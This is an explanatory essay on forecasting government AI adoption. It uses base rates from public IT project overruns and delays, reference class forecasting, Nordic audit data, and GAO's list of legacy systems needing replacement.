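# Forecasting how fast and how well large bureaucracies adopt AI

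## What is being forecast and how past records are used to forecast it

Governments have run large computer projects for decades, and auditors, public inquiries and researchers have recorded how many finished late, cost too much or harmed the people they served. The same organisations are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI). To forecast how fast and how well they will do so, forecasters can start from base rates, which are measures of how often, or by how much, comparable past projects went wrong. Forecasters disagree about whether the old base rates hold for AI, because general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks that nobody built them for, unlike a payroll system.

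When a benefits agency decides to let AI handle claims, someone has to forecast when the system will work, what it will cost and whom it may hurt. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is already near this position. It paid over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit body. About 600,000 claims were pending in July 2026, and 80% of them were waiting for staff to gather evidence, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The department hopes AI will speed up this process.

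### Three stages and three quantities

"The agency uses AI" can mean several things. Individual use means that employees use AI in their work, whether or not the employer arranged it. Organisational adoption means that the employer formally provides AI for work. Integration means that the employer builds AI into an official process in a way that changes the process, its staffing or its decisions.

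A caseworker can reach individual use in about a minute by pasting a confusing medical letter into a chatbot. The State Department has gone further and supplies its staff with a chatbot, StateChat, which one official there estimates saves people about two hours a week (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Neither the caseworker's use nor StateChat has changed how claims move through an office. VA's Automated Decision Support has changed one step, by using machine learning to retrieve evidence for claims processors. A VA official told Congress in July that a trained employee still decides every claim.

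Fast adoption at one stage is weak evidence of fast adoption at another because different things hold each stage back. Individual use needs one willing person. Organisational adoption needs a contract, a security review and a budget line. Integration needs all of those, and usually clean data, new procedures, retrained staff and legal approval as well. VA's figures show how much the stages can differ. The department listed 40 use cases (single applications of AI in its official inventory) in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in 2025, a ninefold rise in two years. The trade outlet GovExec (2026) reported that only 28 of the 367 concerned benefits processing and that most of those were not yet in service. Projecting the ninefold rise onto claims decisions would therefore be badly wrong. Part of the rise may also reflect better record-keeping, since GAO told the department in 2023 to fix its inventory.

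The gap between stages may be short in some agencies. At the October 2026 conference where the StateChat official spoke, an official at the National Institutes of Health said the institute had used AI for personal productivity a year earlier and had since turned to "purpose-built applications". This is weak evidence about benefits claims, because a research body tolerates failure better than a benefits office does, but it is evidence against assuming that adoption always follows the slow path.

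At each stage a forecaster may want to know the time, the cost or the harm, and each needs its own definition. Time needs a start and a finish. "Working" could mean that the agency has switched the system on, that the system is used on most claims, or that the backlog has fallen, and these may be years apart. Analysts usually express cost as the actual cost divided by the estimated cost, so 2.0 means a 100% overrun. This ratio works better for a project with an approved budget and an end date than for a service that an agency rents and pays for by use, and the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy describes AI as "more like a utility than a capital investment".

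Harm is the hardest to count, because no business case contains an estimate of it to compare with the outcome. The forecaster must ask how many people a system hurt, how badly, and how long the authorities took to admit it (the detection lag). In 2026, VA's inspector general found legal or procedural faults in almost all of the automated decisions and letters it reviewed on service-connected death claims. Some left out findings in the claimant's favour. This finding is about automation in general and applies to AI by analogy, but it shows that a system can be fast and fully in use while failing the people it serves.

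Improving one of the three quantities can also worsen another. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that several US states now use AI to flag possible errors in food-assistance cases. Under a recent federal law, most states with payment error rates of at least 6% will eventually have to pay part of the benefits, and the national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year. That gives states a reason to adopt AI quickly. A financial adviser Blake interviewed warned that a state could also cut its spending by checking people more strictly, which would make benefits harder to get for some who qualify. A forecaster who looked only at speed and savings would count the stricter checks as a success.

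### Why a bureaucracy is not a large small firm

A benefits agency cannot adopt or drop an AI service as quickly as a small firm can, and the first obstacle is the law. Statutes fix who is entitled to what, and a dissatisfied claimant can appeal but has no other agency to turn to. VA's claims processors must apply numerous sections of the federal code and weigh the places, dates and illnesses that the law links to toxic exposure. The rules also change, so software that was right last year may be wrong this year. In August 2010, the department began to presume that military service had caused certain diseases linked to Agent Orange, a herbicide, and it then had to decide 260,000 new and previously rejected claims.

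Public bodies also buy slowly. They usually have to write down what they want, invite bids and defend their choice of supplier, and by the time they sign, the AI product they described may be out of date. Annual budgets add to the delay, since legislatures typically grant money a year at a time and an agency must ask for it before it knows what the tool can do. Contracts can also distort the price. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), when a contract lets a supplier recover money later, bidders offer the lowest price they can and then overcharge for the changes they know will come.

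Large bureaucracies also still depend on old computer systems, known as legacy systems, and an AI claims tool needs evidence stored in them. VA failed three times over two decades to modernise its health information system, and its fourth attempt, begun in 2017, is still under way. Large companies have legacy systems and purchasing departments too, so size explains some of the contrast with small firms, and public status explains the rest.

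Staffing is especially important for forecasting harm, because agencies often promise that a human will check what AI produces. An IT manager at the US Agriculture Department called that promise "untenable" after staff cuts, and a member of Congress said that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. A forecast of harm that assumes careful human review therefore also assumes that agencies will have enough staff to do it.

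### The inside view and the outside view

The agency's own planners will probably forecast by listing the steps ahead and adding up the time for each. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) explains why this tends to go wrong. It distinguishes singular information, which describes the case at hand, from distributional information, which describes how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, singular information includes its author, style and plot, while distributional information includes the usual sales of novels. People rely on singular information and neglect distributional information, even when they have little of the former and could easily get the latter.

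The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating how long a project will take or what it will cost, even among people who remember their own past delays. It arises partly because a plan can go wrong in many ways. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is much higher. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going smoothly, the whole plan goes smoothly only about 60% of the time. Adding a safety margin seldom fixes this, because people base the margin on the original estimate and stay too close to it.

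Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually last. Later writers call a forecast from similar past cases the outside view, and a forecast from the details of the case at hand the inside view. The standard illustration, which Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, comes from a team that Kahneman belonged to, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, and thought this team slightly below average. The expert had known this base rate all along but had not thought to apply it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result.

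Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, argues that bad forecasts come from strategic misrepresentation as well as honest error, with promoters deliberately understating costs and overstating benefits to win approval. The evidence for a systematic cause is fairly strong. If bad data or crude models were to blame, errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. In Flyvbjerg's transport data, the average cost overrun was 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years. *Delusion and Deception* attributes part of the difference between rail and roads to incentives, since rail promoters typically compete for scarce national grants and road agencies typically do not. An agency seeking money for an AI programme has incentives closer to those of a rail promoter.

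### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate. The class should be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The forecaster then establishes the distribution of outcomes in that class, including both the spread and the average. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and adjusts its estimate accordingly.

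Of the 172 completed road projects in Flyvbjerg's data, 80% overran their budgets by no more than 32%. An official who will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending on a £100 million motorway should therefore budget £132 million, and one who will accept even odds should budget £115 million. The method was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added a 25% allowance, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers working for the Scottish Parliament instead added percentages based on 46 past rail projects and arrived at £357 million for even odds of overspending and £400 million for a one-in-five risk. This example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because a higher forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

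Kahneman and Tversky's original version had five steps and gave more weight to the planner's own judgement. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates have tracked outcomes in the past, and pulls the estimate towards the class average to match:

forecast = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

The correlation between past predictions and outcomes, *r*, runs from 0 (worthless) to 1 (perfect). In an example from *Delusion and Deception*, planners guess that a railway will cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected forecast is $5.2 billion, but it would be $6.4 billion if *r* were 0.2. Knowing the details of a project narrows the range of likely outcomes less than most people expect. Under standard assumptions, the range for one project is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for similar projects,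 so a correlation of 0.4 narrows it by only 8%. Those assumptions include a normal distribution, and they fail where a few projects go catastrophically wrong.

*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends using at least 20 to 30 past projects for reference class forecasting. In SCL's *Reference Class Forecasting and Realistic Tech Contracts* (2017), the lawyer Michael Bywell uses ten, and doubts that even large organisations can find ten similar IT projects each time they need them. When the British government adopted the method for transport in 2004, its guidance gave only a wide range of uplifts for IT systems, from 10% to 200%, with no underlying distribution.

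Reference class forecasting also depends on the future resembling the past. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts from the assumption that a project will perform no better or worse than similar past ones, and adjusts from there. Flyvbjerg allows planners a lower uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors did. He concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new.

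Believers in rapid AI adoption will argue that AI is an exceptional case. Kahneman and Tversky answered this kind of argument by noting that a forecaster who is often wrong can catch the rare exception only by also declaring many ordinary cases exceptional, and that these false alarms usually do more harm than the correct calls do good. But they accepted that some questions are close to unique, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. On such questions, the expert has little but the details of the case to go on.

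### The reference class problem

Choosing the reference class is the weakest point of the method. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Hájek explains that an event can fall under several descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. He argues that this problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief, although philosophers usually see it as a defect only of the theory that equates probability with frequency in a class. A forecaster who relies on expert judgement instead of statistics therefore still has the problem, because the expert has to decide what the case resembles.

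An AI claims tool belongs to at least three classes. It is an IT project, which an agency commissions, connects to legacy systems and tests, so it should have the delays and overruns of government computing. It is also an office tool like email or the word processor, which staff can pick up within weeks at a modest price per head. And it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose spread economists trace over decades as organisations rearrange their work around it. For forecasting harm, the closest match may be a fourth class, the automated systems that earlier decided who received benefits. All these descriptions are true, and no fact about the tool determines which class is the right one to use.

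Some of the conflict disappears once the forecaster specifies which stage of adoption and which quantity to forecast. The history of office tools is a sensible guide to individual use but a poor guide to integration. IT projects look like a closer comparison for the cost of integration. Disagreement remains about how much the generality of the new models matters, and narrowing the reference class does not settle it. VA's four attempts at one health information system resemble VA's next project more closely than a thousand foreign projects do, but four cases are too few to give a distribution.

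Forecasts of AI itself have the same problem. Most take the inside view and extrapolate technical trends, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). One exception is a 2021 framework by the researcher Tom Davidson, which estimates the chance of human-level AI from the record of past attempts at transformative technologies. Its central estimates range from the 2030s to mid-century, depending largely on what counts as an attempt and how fast research inputs grow.

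Forecasters have partial remedies for the problem of choosing a reference class. Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the quantity being forecast, since development projects that look incomparable in dollars may compare well in percentage overruns. A forecaster can also make a forecast from each of several classes and see whether the answers differ enough to change the decision. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that the problem eases for someone who makes many predictions at once, though the puzzle about a single case remains. A finance ministry with hundreds of projects is thus better placed than an agency with one. IT projects are a practical class to start with, though not necessarily the right one, because researchers have collected budgets and outcomes for many of them. Bywell, for example, cites a study of 1,471.

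## What large databases of IT projects show about cost and delay

The study of 1,471 projects that Bywell cites is Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (2011). The projects went over budget by 27% on average, but about one in six was an outlier, with an average cost overrun of 200%. They and their Oxford colleagues have kept adding projects to their database, which is the source of many of the best-known figures on IT overruns. Base rates for cost and delay therefore depend heavily on how one group chose its projects and what it compared their costs with.

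### How the Oxford researchers collected their projects

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) analyses 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and together cost $56.5 billion in 2015 prices. The researchers asked 367 firms for their records, and the 29 that agreed supplied data on 2,739 projects at 872 firms, because some of the 29 were consultancies or software suppliers with many clients. The other 2,653 projects belonged to 104 US government agencies, which must report estimated and actual IT costs to the White House budget office. The researchers obtained those reports through freedom of information requests.

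The cost ratio is a project's actual cost divided by the estimate in its final business case, excluding the cost of running and maintaining the system afterwards. Both figures were available for 4,677 of the projects. The median ratio was 1.0, so the typical project came in on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. The mean was 1.8. Public projects had a mean of 2.1 and a median of 1.0, and private projects had a mean of 1.4 and a median of 0.9. The highest ratio, 280, came from a small job to customise a workflow, which was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000.

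The database leaves out terminated projects, because organisations rarely keep final figures for them. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Major cost increases and delays in central government IT projects* (2025) gives some idea of what is missing. It examined 1,094 projects at 136 agencies between 2013 and 2024. Agencies had abandoned about 5% of them without any result. Those projects had cost SEK 1.6 billion, out of a total budget of SEK 40 billion.

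This gap also complicates the comparison between sectors. According to McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, written with the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, most companies have procedures for stopping a failing project and many public bodies do not. If companies cancel their worst projects early, those projects disappear from the data, while a government's worst projects continue to completion and push up the public average. Some of the difference between 1.4 and 2.1 may therefore reflect which projects survived to be counted, but these records can't show how much.

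Firms also chose whether to take part. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this makes the figures look too good. Organisations that keep good records probably manage projects better in other ways, and managers with bad overruns have a reason to withhold their data or to pick the most flattering pair of estimate and final cost. This is plausible, but the database also draws on auditors' reports, which may bias it in the other direction because auditors tend to look at projects already in trouble. Flyvbjerg's group says its results hold across types of source, but outsiders can't easily check because many organisations share their data only under non-disclosure agreements.

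The size of overruns did not change significantly over the 13 years that the 2022 paper covers, which supports using these records for forecasting. A forecaster in 2008 could have used the projects of 2002 to 2007 without being badly misled. The paper does not separate projects that used agile methods, which build software in short cycles, from those that planned everything in advance, so it cannot show whether these newer methods help. The most recent projects in its data finished in 2014.

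### Why the average is hard to pin down

In most kinds of project, a high average overrun goes with a high share of bad overruns, but this is not true of IT. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 23 types of project, using data that include 5,360 IT projects. About 18% of the IT projects ran more than 50% over budget, against 27% of rail projects, but the mean cost ratio was 1.73 for IT and 1.39 for rail. A smaller share of IT projects run far over budget, but some of those overruns are enormous. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a normal curve predicts.

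Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the tail of their 2022 data fits a power law, a curve on which the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor each time the value doubles. Above a cost ratio of 2.0, the density of projects at a ratio *x* is proportional to *x* raised to the power −2.3. The 2.3 is the exponent, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. Adding up the density from *x* upwards gives the chance of exceeding *x*, and this step reduces the exponent by one:

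share of tail projects with a ratio above *x* = (*x* / 2)^−1.3

Costs at least doubled in 495 projects, about 11% of those with cost figures. (The paper puts the share at 26.5%, which seems to be a share of the projects that went over budget.) The formula predicts that (5/2)^−1.3 of the projects whose cost at least doubled, or about 30%, will reach five times the estimate, and that about 12% will reach ten times. About 3% of all IT projects should therefore cost at least five times what their business case predicted.

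The exponent also determines whether a power law has a finite mean and variance. The mean is finite if the exponent is above 2, and the variance, which measures how widely values spread around the mean, is finite if the exponent is above 3. In this tail, the cost ratio multiplied by its density shrinks in proportion to *x*^−1.3, fast enough for the mean to be finite. The squared ratio multiplied by its density shrinks only in proportion to *x*^−0.3, too slowly for the variance to be finite. A forecaster can calculate a standard deviation from any sample of IT projects (it was 8.5 in this one), but the figure will tend to keep rising as the sample grows.

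McKinsey's figures allow a rough check. Of the public projects in its data, 14% cost at least twice their budget and 4% at least five times, so 29% of those that doubled reached five times. The formula predicted 30%. The two datasets overlap, which makes this match weaker evidence for the formula. Both grew out of research that the Oxford group and McKinsey began together around 2011, and they cover nearly the same years. Private projects match less well. Only 7% doubled and 1% reached five times, a ratio of about 14%, which is too far below 30% for rounding to explain. This is in tension with the 2022 paper's finding that the tails of its government and company projects did not differ significantly.

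At an exponent of 2.3, the mean is finite but sensitive to small changes in the exponent. The average cost ratio within the tail is 2 × 1.3 / 0.3, or about 8.7 times the estimate. It would be 7.0 at an exponent of 2.4, 12.0 at 2.2, and infinite at 2.0. Among projects that at least double their estimate, the predicted share that reach five times the estimate changes much less, from 28% at 2.4 to 33% at 2.2. The researchers resampled their data 5,000 times and found that the exponent varied with a standard deviation of 0.20, twice the 0.1 steps compared here.

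The 11% of projects in the tail cost 8.7 times their estimates on average and supply about half of the overall mean of 1.8. The remaining 89% average almost exactly 1.0. As one would expect with such a heavy tail, the published averages vary between samples, from 27% over budget in the 2011 sample to 80% in the 2022 one. Under the fitted curve, the largest overrun in a sample should grow with the number of projects raised to the power 0.77, so doubling the sample multiplies the expected worst case by about 1.7.

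The same group has also reached different answers about whether the mean is finite. In the 2022 paper, the exponent was 3.2 for all projects over budget and 2.3 for those above a ratio of 2.0. It fell below 2, which implies an infinite mean, when the researchers started the tail anywhere between 7.1 and 18.8. According to its abstract, *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) found that IT was the only one of 23 project types with an infinite mean. No agency can spend an infinite amount, so the infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve. In practice, a budget office should not expect the average of its past overruns to stabilize as it collects more of them.

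The 2022 paper suggests that IT projects have such a tail because problems spread between connected parts of a system. The researchers simulated projects with 300 components, about half of which had no dependencies, while one had 75 and another had 25. In each of 5,000 runs, one component overran by a random amount, and the overrun spread to the components connected to it. The total costs followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5. This shows that chain reactions could produce a fat tail, but the researchers did not test the mechanism on real projects. The simulated tail also began when costs reached almost 29 times the plan, while the real one begins at twice the plan. If the explanation is right, the projects most at risk of extreme overruns are those that connect to many other systems. An AI tool built into a claims process would fit that description better than a chatbot on an official's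 desk.

### Delay and missing benefits

Delays are easier to forecast than costs because their distribution has a thinner tail. For the 962 projects with schedule data, the 2022 paper gives an exponent of 3.3, so the mean and variance are both finite. Of the projects that take at least twice as long as planned, the fitted curve predicts that about 12% will take at least five times as long. The equivalent figure for cost was 30%.

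Delays are more common than cost overruns, at least in government. In McKinsey's data, which cover more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017, eight in ten public projects finished late, compared with just over half of private ones. Public projects took 3.9 years on average and private ones 2.4. McKinsey suggests several explanations, including slower decisions, trouble recruiting skilled staff, and policy aims that change when the government does, but it does not test them against each other.

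If these averages count only from when managers approve the final plan, they understate the time from first decision to working system. Denmark's national audit office, Rigsrevisionen, measured this earlier period for 96 government projects in *The decision-making phase in government IT projects* (2020). Ministries spent an average of 17 months and DKK 9.8 million between deciding to begin a project and starting development. Spending longer on this phase did not by itself produce better results on price, time or benefits, and neither did any particular development method or way of buying the system.

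There is almost no good evidence on benefits. According to McKinsey, virtually none of the public projects in its database measured their benefits after completion. The Swedish auditors found that most agencies had no systematic method for evaluating benefits. Denmark requires ministries to report on planned benefits, but Rigsrevisionen has found in several reports that ministries had difficulty realising them. A forecaster can therefore get a base rate for how often public IT projects go over budget, but not for how often they achieve their goals.

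McKinsey's finding that only one project in 200 delivers its intended benefits on time and within budget is a poor base rate, because the percentages reported with it are hard to reconcile. McKinsey reports that 59% of projects kept to budget, 47% kept to schedule and 44% delivered their benefits, and that one in 14, about 7%, met both budget and schedule. If 59% met one target and 47% the other, at least 6% must have met both, so a figure of 7% would mean that nearly nine in ten of the projects that kept to budget were late. In the Oxford group's 2022 paper, by contrast, cost and schedule performance tend to go together. The most likely explanation is that McKinsey's percentages come from different subsets of projects, depending on which data each one had.

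### What predicts an extreme overrun

In *Overspend?*, the Oxford researchers Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012) looked for warning signs in 1,355 government projects, mostly American, with an average initial budget of $130 million. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% were outliers, which the researchers defined as more than 25% over budget. If costs had followed a normal curve, fewer than 1% would have been outliers. The typical outlier cost 130% more than planned.

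In that study, standard software was riskier than software written to order, contrary to the common view that buying a finished product is the safe choice. About a quarter of the standard software projects were outliers (the abstract gives 24% and a table 26%), against 18% of the bespoke ones. The finding may not be general, because enterprise resource planning systems had the lowest average cost ratio of any type in the 2022 data, at 1.3. Organisations usually buy these systems as packages to run their finances and supplies. The risk may depend on how much an organisation tries to adapt the product, which neither paper measured.

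Projects that the people involved described as unique were three times as likely to become outliers. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's warning about declaring too many cases exceptional. But the figure alone does not show that believing a project is unique makes it go wrong, since some projects really are unusual and hard, and some managers may call a project unique only once it is already going badly. *Uniqueness Bias* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by comparing perceived uniqueness with performance. A related article, *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2025), examined 219 IT projects in detail and called the results "sobering".

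In the 2012 study, average cost risk also rose by 4.2 percentage points with each additional year of project length. McKinsey found a much steeper relationship among public projects and no significant one among private projects. The 2022 paper, which pooled the two sectors, found no significant difference between short, medium and long projects. Length may therefore be a warning sign in government projects and a poor predictor elsewhere, but the evidence is too inconsistent to quantify the relationship.

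Budzier and Flyvbjerg also found that half of the public projects had suffered budget cuts over the previous four years, averaging 75%. These cuts affect what a median cost ratio of 1.0 means. If a legislature withdraws most of a project's money, actual spending falls below the estimate and the project counts as an underrun, even if it delivers only a fraction of what the agency wanted. Some projects probably finished on budget by delivering less than planned.

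### What the Nordic countries recorded

Denmark offers a useful comparison because its projects can't choose whether to report. Since 2011, government IT projects with budgets of at least DKK 10 million (about $1.6 million) have had to submit a business case, half-yearly status reports and a final report. *Government IT Projects* (2022) used these records to study 54 projects that finished between 2011 and 2020. It applied measures developed by Flyvbjerg's group and found substantially lower cost and schedule overruns than earlier studies had. *Spotlight on the Positives* (Alami, Madsen and Krancher, 2022) reports that the same 54 projects ranged from 52% under budget to 169% over, and that 23 finished under budget.

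Alami and colleagues then interviewed staff from 12 projects that had underrun. In eight, some items had cost less than planned or the project had not used all its contingency money. In three, managers had cut the scope or moved some work into later projects. The interviewees gave more credit to their own practices, such as putting suppliers and officials in one team. People aren't neutral when explaining their own successes, and the researchers did not interview a matching group from projects that had overrun.

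The Danish result does not extend to the biggest projects. *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig, 2025) uses draft figures to compare public IT projects above DKK 200 million (roughly $30 million) in Denmark with Norwegian projects above a similar threshold. The state project model in the table is the set of planning and review rules that Denmark introduced in 2011.

| Svejvig's groups | Projects | Median cost overrun | Mean cost overrun | Largest cost overrun | Mean delay |
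|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Danish, outside the state project model | 8 | 84% | 110% | 313% | 25 months |
| Large Danish, under the state project model | 6 | 26% | 80% | 402% | 31 months |
| Smaller Danish, under the state project model | 62 | 2% | 12% | 178% | 4 months |
| Large Norwegian | 13 | −3% | 2% | 84% | 29 months |

The samples are very small. One of the six large projects under the Danish model overran by 402%, while the other five overran by about 16% on average. The 62 smaller projects are a more reliable basis, and their average overrun of 12% is far below the Oxford figure of 110% for public projects. The gap between small and large projects within Denmark is still wide enough to take seriously, and the Swedish auditors also found that problems were most prominent in large projects.

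Norway's 2% overrun is harder to interpret because it could come from better management, more honest budgets, or a later starting point for the comparison. The Norwegian government estimates the cost it has a 50% chance of staying within and the cost it has an 85% chance of staying within, and outside experts usually check the figures before approval. A budget set at the 85% level should overrun only 15% of the time, even with ordinary management. Four of the 13 Norwegian projects overran. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024), which covers 111 Norwegian projects of various kinds, measures costs against the budget parliament set when it approved funding, after much of the planning was done.

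Rigsrevisionen's 96 projects show that the size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against. Ministries adjusted most budgets and schedules during the decision-making phase, usually upwards, and the auditors concluded that the revised estimates were typically closer to actual spending. If an agency first announces a cost of 100, approves a budget of 150 and spends 165, its overrun is 65% against the announcement and 10% against the approved budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend using the budget set when a project is approved, because they want to know whether the people who approved it had accurate information. An early figure in a minister's speech is therefore likely to be further off than any of these databases report.

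Budgets explain less about delay than about cost. Large Norwegian projects finished 29 months late on average, about as late as the Danish ones, but that average includes one project that was almost nine years late, and the median delay was 14 months. A government that can forecast what a large system will cost may still be unable to forecast when it will work.

### The dispute over the CHAOS reports

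Many people first encountered the idea that IT projects usually fail in the CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, an American research firm. Its 1994 report put the average cost overrun of software projects at 189%. In *How large are software cost overruns?*, Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006) note that researchers, consultants and government advisers often repeated this figure, and they compare it with other surveys to assess its validity. *Double Whammy* (2013), a literature review by Budzier and Flyvbjerg, cites a group of ten studies from outside Standish with average cost overruns of 33% to 34%, less than a fifth of the Standish figure, and average delays of 22%.

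The Standish Group's *Chaos Manifesto* (2011) describes 16 years of research on more than 80,000 completed projects. The firm gathered these cases with eight instruments, including surveys, interviews and reviews of finished projects. But a large number of cases does not help if nobody knows how they were selected.

In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef criticized Standish's definitions. Standish sorts projects into successful, challenged and failed, and counts a project as successful only if it keeps to its original estimates of cost, time and features. Suppose one department adds 50% to every estimate and another gives its best guess. The first will almost always succeed by this standard, and the second will overrun about half the time, although its forecasts are far more useful. A manager can therefore get a better score by making less accurate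 estimates. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects and found that Standish's figures did not reflect what had happened in those projects. They called the averages meaningless because they combine numbers whose biases are unknown.

Some of this criticism also applies to the Oxford database, whose cost ratios divide by estimates from hundreds of organisations with different habits. The 2022 paper responds that estimating practices were similar across its projects, that most estimates were "most likely" figures, and that contingency allowances rarely exceeded 15%. It also uses written records of actual spending and excludes organisations that did not formally track performance. Its figures are therefore much better evidence than the CHAOS reports, but a company that pads its budgets will still look better than one that does not.

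### Which figures hold across datasets

The most consistent finding is that the typical project finishes close to its budget. The median overrun was about zero in both the 2012 and 2022 Oxford studies, 2% for smaller Danish projects and −3% for large Norwegian ones. The large Danish projects are the only exception. In government, more than half of projects finished late in every group in Svejvig's comparison and in McKinsey's public data.

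The share of projects that go badly over budget is fairly steady, but the well-known "one in six" is less solid than it appears. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's 18% counts projects more than 25% over budget, while the 18% in the 2026 paper counts those more than 50% over. If the data were alike, the higher threshold would give a smaller share, so part of the agreement is a coincidence. Costs at least doubled for 11% of all projects in the 2022 data, and for 14% of public and 7% of private projects in McKinsey's. All of these figures come from related datasets. The Swedish audit is independent and found major delays and cost increases in almost half of its projects, but its summary does not define "major".

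Average overruns vary most, because a few extreme projects can double them and because they change with country and size. The 2022 paper split its projects into thirds by estimated cost and found no significant difference between the groups' tails, which appears to contradict the Danish evidence on size. But the average estimate in that study was $6.6 million, so the largest third cannot have averaged more than about $20 million, and Denmark would class most projects of that size as small. The test therefore can't show whether projects of $100 million behave differently.

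A planner with an ordinary public IT project could reasonably start by assuming even odds of staying within budget, a one-in-seven chance of spending at least twice the budget, and a four-in-five chance of finishing late. For a project above about $30 million, the Danish figures are a reason to expect worse, and the Norwegian figures are a reason to ask how the budget was set. The averages are much less useful, because an agency that budgets for the mean overrun will set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the few that go wrong.

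These odds also apply only to projects that end. VA has not completed any of its attempts to modernise its health information system, so they would probably not appear in a database of finished projects. The longest replacements of old government systems are the most likely to be missing, and most of what is known about them comes from auditors who followed them one at a time.

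## How long governments take to replace old systems

In June 2019, GAO ranked 65 old computer systems across the US government and identified the ten that most needed replacing. GAO's *Information Technology* (2019) withholds their names for security reasons but describes what they do. One stored taxpayers' records, and another helped to run the dams and power plants on a river. The oldest was 51 years old. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three of the ten, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). Because GAO chose the ten systems in advance, the count includes the seven unfinished replacements.

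### What became of the ten

The three finished projects belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Defense, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025). All three were fairly small. Agencies had estimated costs for six of the ten replacements in 2019, and these three were among the four cheapest, at between $750,000 and $12 million. The Defense project may also have left old code in place, because the Air Force planned to move the system to the cloud first and rewrite the code later, as funding allowed.

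Agencies expected to complete four of the other seven within a few years and two in five years or more. The Department of Education was aiming for September 2025 and Transportation for 2026. Health and Human Services was about a decade from finishing, and Homeland Security had not set a date for the remaining one.

Several of these dates had already slipped a long way. In 2019 the Department of the Interior planned to replace its dam control system by January 2020. The 2025 list includes an Interior system that matches it by age, with a planned completion date of August 2027. The system had only 49 users, and its replacement was supposed to cost $4.5 million. Interior was one of only two agencies whose 2019 plans met all of GAO's criteria, so a complete plan did not guarantee finishing on time. Health and Human Services expected in 2019 to finish within about five years. According to *Information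 Technology* (Walsh, 2023), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, Transportation officials told GAO in April 2022 that their new system would go live that autumn.

### A completion rate from ten cases

About 5.7 years passed between the two dates, and at the end 70% of the systems were still waiting. Suppose that every unfinished system has the same chance of completion each year. The share still unfinished after *t* years is then

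share unfinished = e^(−*rt*)

Setting the share to 0.7 and *t* to 5.7 gives *r* = 0.063, so agencies finish about 6% of the remaining systems each year. At that rate, half would be done after ln 2 / 0.063, or about 11 years, in the middle of 2030.

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. With three completions out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is 7% to 65%. The low end implies a completion rate of 1.2% a year and a median wait of 57 years, and the high end implies 17% a year and a median of under four years. The 80% interval for the median is still about 5 to 32 years. The data are evidence against a typical wait of two or three years, but they don't show whether governments are slow or extremely slow.

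If the agencies' dates all hold, half of the ten will be finished by 2026 or 2027, seven or eight years after GAO drew up the list. But these dates come from the agencies' own plans, and earlier dates in the same set were off by years, so the 11-year figure seems the better starting point.

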